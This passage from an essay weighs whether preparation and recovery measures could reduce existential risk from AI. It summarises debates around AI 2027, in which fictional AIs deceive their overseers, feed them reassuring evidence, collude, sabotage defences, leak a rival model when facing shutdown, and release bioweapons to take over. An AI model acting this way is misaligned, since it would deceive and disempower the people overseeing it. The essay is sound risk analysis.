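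A smaller gap in intelligence could still be very dangerous. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through their numbers. He assumes, as a published forecast does, that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. The computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

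But several hundred million copies need data centres and electricity. Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to unplug the servers would make things harder for the AIs, although he expects a large population of them to find a way round it. Secure laboratories, weapons isolated from networks and rehearsed shutdowns could affect the outcome of such a contest. Humanity might still lose, but g and e would not have to be close to 1. The argument that preparation is useless applies even less to the terrorist in the book's supplement, whose AI is much weaker than a superintelligence. Vaccines and quarantine would help against the terrorist's pathogen as they would against any other.

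The gap might also open slowly. In a LessWrong comment on MIRI's essay *The Problem*, a critic argued that AIs about as good as people at broad skills could exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, and that the world would have changed by the time those arrived. The critic thought a three-year window of this kind would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

A defender of the essay replied by imagining a city that raises a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, it eventually becomes strong enough to burn the city, and what its keepers learned while it was young and harmless must then work on the first try. The critic answered that a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

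The dragon analogy is a better argument about alignment than about resilience, because it concerns whether keepers can know that a grown dragon is tame. A slow-growing dragon would also give the city years to build in stone and train its fire brigade. These preparations might not be enough, but the city would be better placed than if it faced a full-grown dragon without warning.

The case that preparation is useless assumes that humanity would have no strong AI on its side. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes this in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, on his site Understanding AI. He points out that a person can get a roughly even chance against a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. That first AI would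 then have to outsmart people who were taking advice from the second-best AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. A company's good intentions wouldn't help, because an AI's preferences, as *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* puts it, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Karnofsky likewise thinks a balance of power among companies and governments offers little protection if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate.

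Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than the book assumes and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If some strong systems stayed loyal, they could search for unlisted methods of attack and help people block them before a hostile AI used them. Preparation would also serve a clear purpose by keeping people and their AI defenders working long enough to respond.

The usefulness of resilience therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is. Someone who expects most advanced systems to be loyal and a few to go wrong has good reason to prepare, because the loyal systems could help. That help would be missing if every superintelligence were misaligned, but showing that one system might go wrong is not enough to justify expecting that all of them will.

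If the AI kills everyone, what happens to it afterwards makes no difference to humanity. If some people survive, their defeat is permanent only if the AI keeps control or leaves the world too damaged for them to rebuild.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay published on LessWrong in January 2026, offers historical support for the idea that a superintelligence could gain lasting control. It compares a superintelligence to the Normans, who used better planning and coordination to turn a small base into durable rule over larger and older societies. It also compares a misaligned AI to the European states that divided up Africa and treated its people as raw material for their own plans. These cases show that a newcomer with few resources can win, but also that durable rule can end, since most of Africa was independent again within about a century.

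An AI might hold power for longer than an empire. It wouldn't age, it could copy itself in minutes, and MIRI expects it to resist any attempt to change its goals. But it might attack before it could maintain its own power stations and chip factories, and then break down once the people who ran them were dead. Any survivors could then rebuild, and seeds, tools and manuals could be as valuable to them as after a nuclear war. The argument rules this out only with the added assumption that the AI is too capable to make such a mistake.

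### Whether the AI's success is shown or only assumed

Kraus's main complaint is that this part of the book doesn't establish that the AI, Sable, would win. Intelligence is not the same as power, he writes, and Sable gets past one obstacle after another because the story is written that way. Several of those obstacles could be made harder to get past. Better security at AI companies might stop Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories might stop it from starting a pandemic. Cheap language models could constantly read an advanced AI's outputs and messages for signs of a plot.

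Kraus also finds the people in the story implausibly passive. Sable can solve one of the most important open problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. He thinks job losses, scams and attacks involving AI could alarm the public long before a superintelligence exists. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a separate book to support their sweeping claim that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks.

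Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which plan a real AI would use, so a defense against Sable's plan wouldn't satisfy them. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they point out that anyone playing Stockfish can predict that it will win, but predicting its moves would take someone at least as good at chess. They argue that, likewise, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will succeed.

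Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the argument with the book's distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls". It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, but hard to predict how each of its molecules will move. In this argument, the exact course of an AI takeover is a hard call and the result is an easy one.

This is a good answer to a critic who says the danger isn't real until someone describes the winning plan in detail, because a weaker player can't be expected to predict the stronger player's moves. It also explains why working out how to block every step of the plan in the Sable story would prove little, since a superintelligence could use a different one.

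The comparison assumes, however, that the AI is the stronger player. People trust Stockfish to win because it has an enormous record of games played under fixed rules. Superintelligence has no such record against humanity. Chess also has simple rules, both players can see the whole board, and they start with equal pieces. Lee argues that a small difference in skill can decide the game because the pieces are equal. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. He adds that the physicists who made the atomic bomb possible were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians stayed in charge.

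Chess players can make up for unequal skill by having the stronger player start without a piece. A beginner still wouldn't beat Stockfish if the program started without a pawn, but an ordinary club player has a real chance if it starts without its queen. A big enough handicap can outweigh superhuman skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* accepts that the program AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters working together, even if they had a day for each move, but still concludes from chess that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

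Yudkowsky and Soares could respond that the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be far larger than the one between a club player and Stockfish, and that an AI, unlike a chess player, can add to its forces by inventing weapons or copying itself. They may be right, but that depends on how capable the AI will be and how fast it can gain resources. The fact that strong chess players beat weak ones can't settle either question.

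Resilience measures are useless against a superintelligence that would win from any starting position, but a secure laboratory or an isolated weapons system could decide the outcome against one that is stronger than humans but starts with few resources. The Stockfish reply, which compares facing a superintelligence to playing a chess engine, gives good reason to expect defeat in the first case, but it doesn't show which case people will face.

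## The case that recovery matters, and why it depends on facing AI a second time

A disaster that kills billions is existential only if the loss is permanent. Defenders of recovery measures therefore argue that the long-run harm depends largely on what happens afterwards, and that stored food, tools and knowledge could influence this.

The case for recovery covers disasters whose survivors don't face a hostile superintelligence, such as a war that AI helped to start, a terrorist's pathogen, or an AI takeover that people defeated at a terrible cost. But a civilisation that recovers fully will eventually be able to build advanced AI again, or for the first time if the disaster came before anyone had built it. Recovery secures humanity's future only if that attempt goes well.

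### Why a setback might cost more than time

GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) argues against the view that preventing extinction matters far more than preventing lesser disasters. Some people who care most about the very long-term future have argued for this view because they expect humanity to recover eventually from anything short of extinction, with its prospects roughly unchanged.

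The progress of the last few centuries is unprecedented, and historians disagree about its causes. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that it depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would have developed computers or antibiotics. The historian David Christian thought that industrialisation, very broadly understood, was almost inevitable for a species that can pass on so much knowledge, but he warned that many historians distrust such claims. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed this culture might end progress permanently.

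Past disasters don't establish whether humanity would fully recover from a global catastrophe. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population, and the Black Death struck before the rapid progress began. GiveWell compares humanity to a sapling that loses 40% of its branches in a storm. An owner who knows little about trees might see that it was still alive but couldn't be confident that it would grow into a great redwood.

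One danger after a disaster is a "risky stall", in which science stops advancing for decades but people can still make the weapons they already knew how to make. This could happen because inventing new technology takes experienced scientists, students to learn from them, and institutions that support both, while using existing technology takes much less. During the stall, a second catastrophe could cause human extinction, or an authoritarian regime could take hold and use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

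In a post, GiveWell guesses that recovery from a disaster short of extinction is significantly more likely than not. It still considers such disasters important because they are much more likely than extinction. For example, if they were 20 times as likely, and one in 20 permanently ruined humanity's prospects, they would add as much to the long-run risk as extinction does.

AI is a possible exception, since a misaligned superintelligence might make extinction the more likely outcome. But according to the post, deliberate misuse of AI by people is arguably more likely than extinction caused by a misaligned AI. Recovery measures could help after many kinds of misuse, as they could after a war.

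### Sisyphus risk

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic about rebuilding. Even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, he puts the chance that civilisation would eventually regain today's level of technology at well over 95%. But he thinks such a catastrophe could still add to existential risk, because civilisation would have to go through the "time of perils" again, the period when it can destroy itself but can't yet make itself safe.

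He calls the added danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing a boulder up a hill. If people developed superintelligence safely and a war then threw civilisation back by a century or more, their descendants would have to rebuild industry, develop advanced AI and solve the alignment problem again.

If S is the chance of such a setback and x is the existential risk in the second run, the added risk is:

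Sisyphus risk = S × x

MacAskill starts from Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that existential risk this century is about one in six, or 17%. That leaves an 83% chance of getting through the first run. If 10% of the civilisations that get through then suffer a setback, the overall chance of such a setback, S, is 8.3%. With the same 17% risk in the second run, this adds about 1.4 percentage points, raising the total risk to about 18.4%.

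The added risk from facing AI a second time can matter much more for a single cause. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war sets civilisation back after it has developed human-level AI, and a 10% existential risk when civilisation faces AI again. Together, these add 0.5 percentage points, bringing the total risk from nuclear war to 0.6%, six times the direct risk. The 5% and 10% are only assumptions, but they show how an estimate that counts only direct routes to extinction could miss most of the danger from a nuclear war.

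A rebuilt civilisation might also collapse again. If every run carried a 10% existential risk, and half of the civilisations that survived a run were then thrown back, the eventual risk E would satisfy:

E = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.50 × E)

This gives an E of about 18%, nearly double the risk of a single run. If only a tenth of the survivors were set back, E would be about 11%, and lowering the risk of each run by one percentage point would reduce it about ten times as much as lowering the chance of a setback by one percentage point. This is because making runs safer helps every time civilisation goes through one, while setbacks matter in this model only because they lead to more runs.

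### How a setback could follow human-level AI

Many people expect that advanced AI will either be hostile and kill or disempower everyone, or be aligned and prevent wars and pandemics from then on. Sisyphus risk would be very small in either case.

MacAskill thinks this assumes too quick and complete a transition. Several rival states or companies might have superintelligence without agreeing on how to use it. AI could improve disease monitoring but also make biological weapons cheaper, and it could speed up escalation in a crisis between nuclear powers. A single AI that everyone trusted to overrule governments might prevent these dangers, but he sees no guarantee that one will exist soon. The first few decades after human-level AI could therefore still be dangerous.

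Besides pandemics and nuclear war, he considers a failed AI takeover. People, perhaps helped by loyal AI systems, might defeat the attempt but lose most of the world's electrical grid in the fighting. He also describes a slower route, in which frightened societies ban advanced AI and their populations shrink for centuries, until they can no longer sustain complex industries.

Some of these cases are weaker once robots can run mines, power stations and factories. Robots don't catch diseases or need farms, so a few of them might preserve nearly all of civilisation's skills even if a pandemic killed most people. A 10% chance of a pandemic setback after that point looks too high. This objection is less convincing for a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and chip factories the robots need, and it doesn't apply to the years before capable robots are common.

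### What a better chance of recovery is worth

MacAskill treats recovery as certain in his calculation. Recovery measures have value only if recovery is uncertain, so estimating that value requires one more quantity, R, the chance that civilisation recovers after a setback. This extension and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from his work.

After a setback, humanity comes through only if it recovers and then survives the second run. The chance of both is R × (1 − x), so the existential risk from setbacks is:

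S × [1 − R × (1 − x)]

If recovery were certain, R would be 1 and this would reduce to S × x, as before. If preparations raise the chance of recovery by ΔR, the risk falls by:

S × ΔR × (1 − x)

Suppose the chance of a setback is 5% and preparations raise the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. The benefit depends heavily on x:

| Existential risk in the second run (x) | Reduction in existential risk |
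|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 points |
| 50% | 0.25 points |
| 90% | 0.05 points |

The same stores, manuals and seeds reduce existential risk nine times as much in the top row of the table as in the bottom row. If the next attempt at AI would probably fail too, most of the civilisations that these preparations rescued would be lost later anyway. Someone who thinks people have almost no chance of aligning a superintelligence therefore has little reason to value recovery as a defence against existential risk, though it would still spare survivors a great deal of suffering.

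If the chance of recovery is already 95%, as MacAskill's estimate would suggest, preparations can raise it by at most five points. Even perfect preparation would then be worth at most about 0.23 points at an x of 10%. Recovery measures matter most to people who doubt that survivors would rebuild on their own but think that a rebuilt civilisation would handle AI well.

Preparations could also make the second run safer. Lowering x by Δx reduces the risk by S × R × Δx. With S at 5% and R at 95%, lowering x by ten percentage points reduces the risk by about 0.48 percentage points, whether x falls from 90% to 80% or from 20% to 10%. So if the second run looks very dangerous, helping survivors handle AI better does far more good than making them slightly more likely to rebuild.

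The formula for recovery measures also applies to a setback that comes before anyone has built superintelligence, but the setback itself has a different effect on existential risk. Civilisation would have had to face the dangers of AI anyway, so a war that only postponed this would add no existential risk. A war would add risk if the survivors might never recover, or if facing AI later would be more dangerous than facing it without the delay.

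### What the first attempt reveals about the second

A second attempt need not carry the same risk as the first, even if nobody learns anything in between. Suppose heads means success, and a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides. A fair coin that lands heads once may land tails on the next toss, while a two-headed coin will land heads every time.

Aligning superintelligence might be risky every time, or it might be consistently easy or consistently hard, with people unsure which. If it is consistently easy, a civilisation that managed it before a nuclear war will manage it again afterwards. MacAskill therefore accepts that the risk of misaligned AI should be lower the second time than his simple model implies. He adds that engineered pandemics seem to depend more on chance, so surviving them once is less reassuring.

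The same reasoning makes a failed first attempt bad news. Suppose there is a five-in-six chance that alignment is easy, with a 2% risk of failure per attempt, and a one-in-six chance that it is hard, with a 50% risk. The overall risk of failure on the first attempt is 10%. What happens on that attempt changes the odds for the next one. With S and ΔR as before, the results are:

| When the setback comes | Risk in the second run | Value of recovery measures |
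|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has built superintelligence | 10% | 0.45 points |
| After people have aligned it | 6% | 0.47 points |
| After a misaligned one has nearly won | 42% | 0.29 points |

Recovery measures are thus least valuable after a disaster that misaligned AI caused, even if the AI is gone. The disaster would be evidence that alignment is hard, and the survivors would have to solve it with fewer resources. The calculation leaves out what they might learn, which could lower the 42% considerably.

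### Knowledge, warnings and time

MacAskill thinks a civilisation set back by a century would probably lose most of what people now know about alignment. Nearly all the written knowledge is stored digitally. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power, and hard drives left idle for decades often need expert repair. A working drive would be of little use without compatible computers and software. Much practical knowledge isn't written down, and a collapse that killed 90–99% of people would kill most of the few researchers who have it.

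There are reasons to be less pessimistic. Digital files are easy to copy, so they can outlast any one machine if people keep moving them to new ones. The central ideas might also fit into a short book. Putz, in a reply to MacAskill, expects a rebuilding society to work very hard at recovering knowledge from the old one, even deciphering old hard drives. An investor or scientist who knew which technologies had succeeded the first time would have a huge advantage.

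In this search, survivors might recover safety research and also the methods for building powerful AI, which could be more valuable commercially and exist in more copies. So x depends on how much of each kind of knowledge survives. A society that kept the methods for building AI but lost those for controlling it might be in more danger than one that had to rediscover both. But some current alignment techniques closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable, so people who rediscovered one kind might well find the other.

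Hardware raises a similar problem. MacAskill expects most data centres to be full of machines that no longer work after several decades without maintenance. But many chips might still work after a setback of only ten years, which is probably more likely than one of a hundred. If an aligned superintelligence had also survived, people could restart it and avoid much of the second run. If the setback had come before anyone solved alignment, people could resume AI development soon after losing many of the researchers and regulators who made it safer.

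MacAskill suggests printing the main findings of alignment research on acid-free paper or microfilm, or etching them in metal, and storing copies in several places so that people could read them with simple tools centuries later. This would be cheap, and it is one of the few recovery measures aimed directly at x. It would help only if alignment research had produced findings worth keeping before the collapse.

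Survivors might also be more careful. Putz thinks that if the old civilisation had reached human-level AI, its successors would learn of this early and govern AI very differently. They wouldn't have to argue about whether human-level AI was possible. But he also notes that they would know how profitable AI could be, and might invest in it sooner and develop it faster.

MacAskill doubts that the memory of a disaster would help much, because he doesn't think the 1918 flu prepared people for COVID-19. That comparison is disputable, since the world developed COVID-19 vaccines very quickly, and experience of earlier epidemics may have helped. What survivors learn also depends on the disaster. Survivors of a failed AI takeover would have good reason to fear AI, but survivors of a nuclear war might conclude only that they needed better weapons than their enemies.

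A collapse would delay AI, possibly by centuries. People could use the time to study alignment and improve their institutions, but they might equally spend it trying to grow enough food. Delay is useful mainly before dangerous technologies return, because a slow recovery adds risk if it prolongs the period in which people can destroy themselves. At a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per year, a civilisation has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 dangerous years. If scarce fuel and metals made the same progress take 400 years, the chance would fall to 67%.

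### Who would govern the second attempt

A rebuilt society could successfully align AI and still suffer an existential catastrophe if a tyrant controlled it. Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on collapse, recovery and existential risk in Centeno's *How worlds collapse* (2023), and summarised it in a comment on a video about collapse by A Happier World. He considers it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or be permanent, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

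In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill predicts that a global culture after a catastrophe would be "less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial, and less morally open-minded". He also thinks that the world is more democratic today than it would usually be if history were run again, and that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies. North America and Europe, for example, would be among the main targets in a nuclear war.

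In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, OscarD (2026) considers this too confident. Russia and China would also be badly hit. If the war caused a nuclear winter, the least affected places would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are far from the likely targets. Australia and New Zealand also seem to be among the places best able to feed themselves in the dark and cold. All three regions are unusually democratic, so the war might leave a larger share of survivors living in democracies. OscarD's ranking of regions relies partly on answers from language models, though it is consistent with a study of which islands would best withstand a loss of sunlight. The ranking also applies only to nuclear winter, and a pandemic could spare different places.

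OscarD argues that, in the long run, the typical surviving community matters less than the first one to industrialise and spread across the world. Democratic and inclusive institutions seem to support economic growth, so that community could well be a democracy. If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people might also remember democracy and want it back. OscarD still agrees with MacAskill that the recovered world would probably be less democratic than today's.

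OscarD had Anthropic's model Claude list and score 74 major civilisations to see how often democracy arises on its own, and checked the borderline cases by hand. About four seemed to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. This suggests that democracy could arise again somewhere among several dozen isolated societies. OscarD calls the evidence weak, and it doesn't show whether the new democracies would be the ones to build AI.

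The two also differ on moral values. Ruthless people might do well in the first months after a collapse by seizing food, but OscarD expects communities that cooperate to do better over the following years. Some moral beliefs, such as that slavery is wrong, would probably be passed on. The argument is plausible for cooperation within a community but less reassuring about relations between communities, and OscarD agrees with MacAskill that international relations could become more suspicious and combative. Hostile blocs would then have the same reasons to race for AI that Rendall and colleagues see in today's rivalries, and the memory of a war might give them another.

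MacAskill thinks society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so he expects a second run to be more dangerous than the first. In one of his examples, existential risk from AI is 5% in the first run and 20% in the second. With a 10% chance of a setback in between, Sisyphus risk is about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original AI risk. By the formula above, with a second-run risk of 20%, recovery measures would still have 80% of the value they would have if the second run were perfectly safe. His pessimism about values is therefore a strong reason to prevent setbacks but only a weak argument against preparing to recover from them.

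David Denkenberger, replying to OscarD, points out that good values might return too late. A catastrophe could make global totalitarianism more likely, and such a regime might become permanent. Even if values got worse only for a time, people might build human-level AI during that time and lock the worse values into it. Preparing for a catastrophe could also reduce this danger. Countries that know they can feed everyone by cooperating have less reason to ban food exports or fight over farmland, and governments that come through a crisis this way are more likely to trust one another when they next decide how to build AI.

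## Whether defences could hold against AI-made pathogens, hacking and persuasion

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued about whether defences could stop an attack by AI. Their exchange began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI wipes out humanity. Buterin thought the people in this ending had implausibly weak defences.

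### How the AI wins

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race to build advanced AI, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, a few months behind. In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people.

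Agent-5 gains power mainly through office politics and lobbying. It gives officials excellent advice, makes sure the company's overseers see reassuring evidence, and uses the fear of China to win a place in the military. People probably have their last plausible chance to control their own future in December 2027, though almost nobody notices.

In one ending of the scenario AI 2027, AI-run industrial zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree on a joint successor called Consensus-1, and the public takes the agreement for a peace settlement. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed until it activates them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, including those in bunkers and submarines.

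### Giving both sides the new technology

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI to take longer. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely change, even though people in the scenario have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

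Buterin's defences against pathogens are air filtering and ultraviolet disinfection, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system in general. He guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out if countermeasures push that average below one. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of around 15, so an 18-fold cut would leave each case infecting about 0.8 others, and the outbreak would end.

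These figures assume that the measures reach nearly everyone. If only half of infections would otherwise have happened in places that now have clean air, cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the combined factor falls from 18 to about 7. Each measles case would then infect two others and the outbreak would grow, although a disease with a reproduction number of 5 would still die out. A half-finished programme could therefore stop many pathogens, but perhaps not one that an AI had designed to spread as well as possible.

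The weapons in *AI 2027* also spread without making anyone ill at first, so people wouldn't know to quarantine. Buterin proposes continuously sequencing genetic material from the environment, which can reveal unknown viruses. He doubts that a pathogen without early symptoms could spread worldwide undetected. He doesn't expect people to come through such a war unharmed, but he thinks a defence that falls well short of complete success could still help them a lot. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

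Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects defenders to win in the long run because a software company can run the best bug-finding AI on its code before releasing it, and an attacker who runs the same AI later will find no bugs that the company missed. He expects some bugs to remain where programmers can't say exactly what they want the software to do, or where nobody cares much about security, but he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. He also cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, but an AI research tool compiled the figures, so they are weak evidence.

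He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking thousands of times faster than a person, couldn't write secure code, then superintelligence must be much weaker than it is in the scenario. This is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't establish that the copies would want to write secure code for people.

Buterin recommends defending against persuasion with a less centralised internet and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI almost as clever. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that scans messages for scams and rumours. Giving everyone such an assistant would take too long on the scenario's timetable, so Buterin would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

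All this depends on three conditions that he lists. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep", meaning protect people from attack, than try to find and stop every attacker. He argues that stopping every attacker would require surveillance on a huge scale, probably under one dominant power, and that a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system and use it against people. Filters and secure software have no central controls to seize. In his reply, Kokotajlo also prefers protection where there is a choice, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that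 the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy whatever else people do.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and answered it point by point. He accepts that careful countermeasures could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, and that a friendly AI and its company could deploy them fast enough. But he doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors, buy them or drive them out of business during 2028, so nearly all the AIs developing new medicines and security tools would belong to the two misaligned groups.

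Even if an independent, aligned AI survived, Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be fatal, because the stronger AI could find a strategy that the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months.

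How much a six-month lag matters depends on how AI capability grows. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, their relative strengths stay the same, but if the growth rate keeps rising, the leader pulls further ahead. Suppose capability can be measured on a single scale and doubles every four months. An AI six months behind is then always about a third as capable as the leader. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lag leaves it 1/64 as capable. Kokotajlo's fear fits a shrinking doubling time much better than a constant one.

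Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so people would be asking it for their defences. If a particular technology could prevent a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He thinks having hundreds of companies might not help either, since they would train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

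Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that an AI might reveal its sabotage by failing to produce defences. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ones and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could retrain the AI. Kokotajlo disagreed. He said that outside experts could already list measures OpenAI ought to take to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that OpenAI might be taking none of the top ten. Few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, and he expects that OpenBrain's staff would also fail to agree that their AI was evil.

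Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, pointed out that a company has far more power over its own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but in his scenario, *AI 2027*, the leadership has come to trust it. Davidson's test therefore doesn't fit that scenario, though it works for a company that distrusts its AI and knows what good defences look like.

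Davidson also questioned whether a six-month lag matters much. Robots and factories take years to build, both for an AI planning a takeover and for people installing filters, so he thought defenders could start six months late without a serious disadvantage.

Kokotajlo agrees that countermeasures might prevent a single attack from wiping people out, and says that real events would probably be messier than his story. But he argues that a country would need more than a secure power grid to stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. France, for example, would have to beat an army of robots built by the combined industries of China and the United States. Clean air and early detection could therefore lower the chance that an attack kills nearly everyone at once, but would do little to stop the AI from later taking permanent control.

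### Whether rival AIs would take humanity's side

Having several strong AIs helps only if at least one is aligned. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of aligning its AI. If the companies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises quickly with the number of companies. But Demski's point about similar methods suggests that they might all fail together. To allow for this, suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody's methods work, and that otherwise each company has a 40% chance of success. Each company's overall chance is then still 20%.

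| Number of companies | At least one aligned AI, if results are independent | At least one aligned AI, if methods may fail for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |

In the last column, the chance cannot exceed 50%, however many companies there are. Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one AI is misaligned, and competition may lower every company's chance by leaving less time for safety work.

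Much like Yudkowsky and Soares, Finnveden expects that AIs would work together against people if all of them were misaligned. Davidson asked why they wouldn't side with people. A single AI that accepted an offer from humans could expose all the others. People can also back their promises with courts and contracts, while AIs plotting an illegal takeover have shown one another that they lie. Finnveden favours trying to make such deals but doubts that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thinks people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or trust any tool it gave them for checking that it kept its word.

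Davidson's argument is convincing when applied to AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people and would be content with a modest payment, but less so once people can't judge which AI is telling the truth about the others.

Kokotajlo had challenged Buterin and Davidson to write a scenario in which defence works. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a race among several AIs in which three American companies start within about a month of each other. One of them produces an aligned AI, Elara-3. Agent-4, facing shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with China's misaligned AI and persuades over a dozen governments to run copies of it. The two allies put their chance of taking over at 10%, so they negotiate a deal that leaves people the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

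A story can't show that this would happen, and Kokotajlo found it a bit too optimistic, but it does describe advantages on each side. An aligned AI is telling the truth when it says it can be trusted, and it can count on human help, which in the story includes most of the computing power. A misaligned AI can break laws without asking anyone's permission and can concentrate on whichever field makes attack easiest. In the story, Agent-4 and its ally would have won with more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

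### How much time defenders would have

The argument about six-month lags can be put more exactly. Let W be the time between a hostile AI becoming able to plan a takeover and being ready to carry it out. The defenders' AI reaches the same level after a lag, L, and someone decides to build defences after a warning delay, T. If installing them then takes a time D, they are ready before the attack when:

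max(L, T) + D < W

Defenders need both the technology and a decision to use it, so the first term is the longer of the technology lag (L) and the delay in deciding (T). In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so the window (W) is about 31 months. If the technology lags by six months and the decision is immediate, defenders have 25 months for installation, which supports Davidson. If nobody acts for two years, they have seven months.

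W isn't fixed, because the AI can choose when to strike. Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still switch Agent-5 off. If filters and sensors were about to prevent a later attack, it might risk attacking earlier. Defences would still have helped by forcing it to attack while it was weaker.

A bigger problem for Buterin's argument is that people in the story lose control of their institutions within a month or two of Agent-5's arrival, long before anyone releases a pathogen. By 2029 all three of his conditions have failed. If W is measured up to the loss of control, it is one or two months, and no building programme that starts after Agent-5 appears could finish in time. Biological defences might still prevent extinction, but who governs afterwards depends more on the persuasion of a few hundred officials in late 2027.

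Preparing before dangerous AI exists reduces D, and protecting potential targets has an advantage here that neither man stresses. People must agree that an AI is dangerous before they will act to stop it, but a school can install air filters to reduce colds, and a bank can fix its software to keep out thieves, without anyone suspecting an AI. For these measures T can be zero, or even negative.

### AI in the hands of laboratory novices

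More of the evidence so far concerns people misusing AI than AI acting alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly chose 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models' extra safety filters were switched off.

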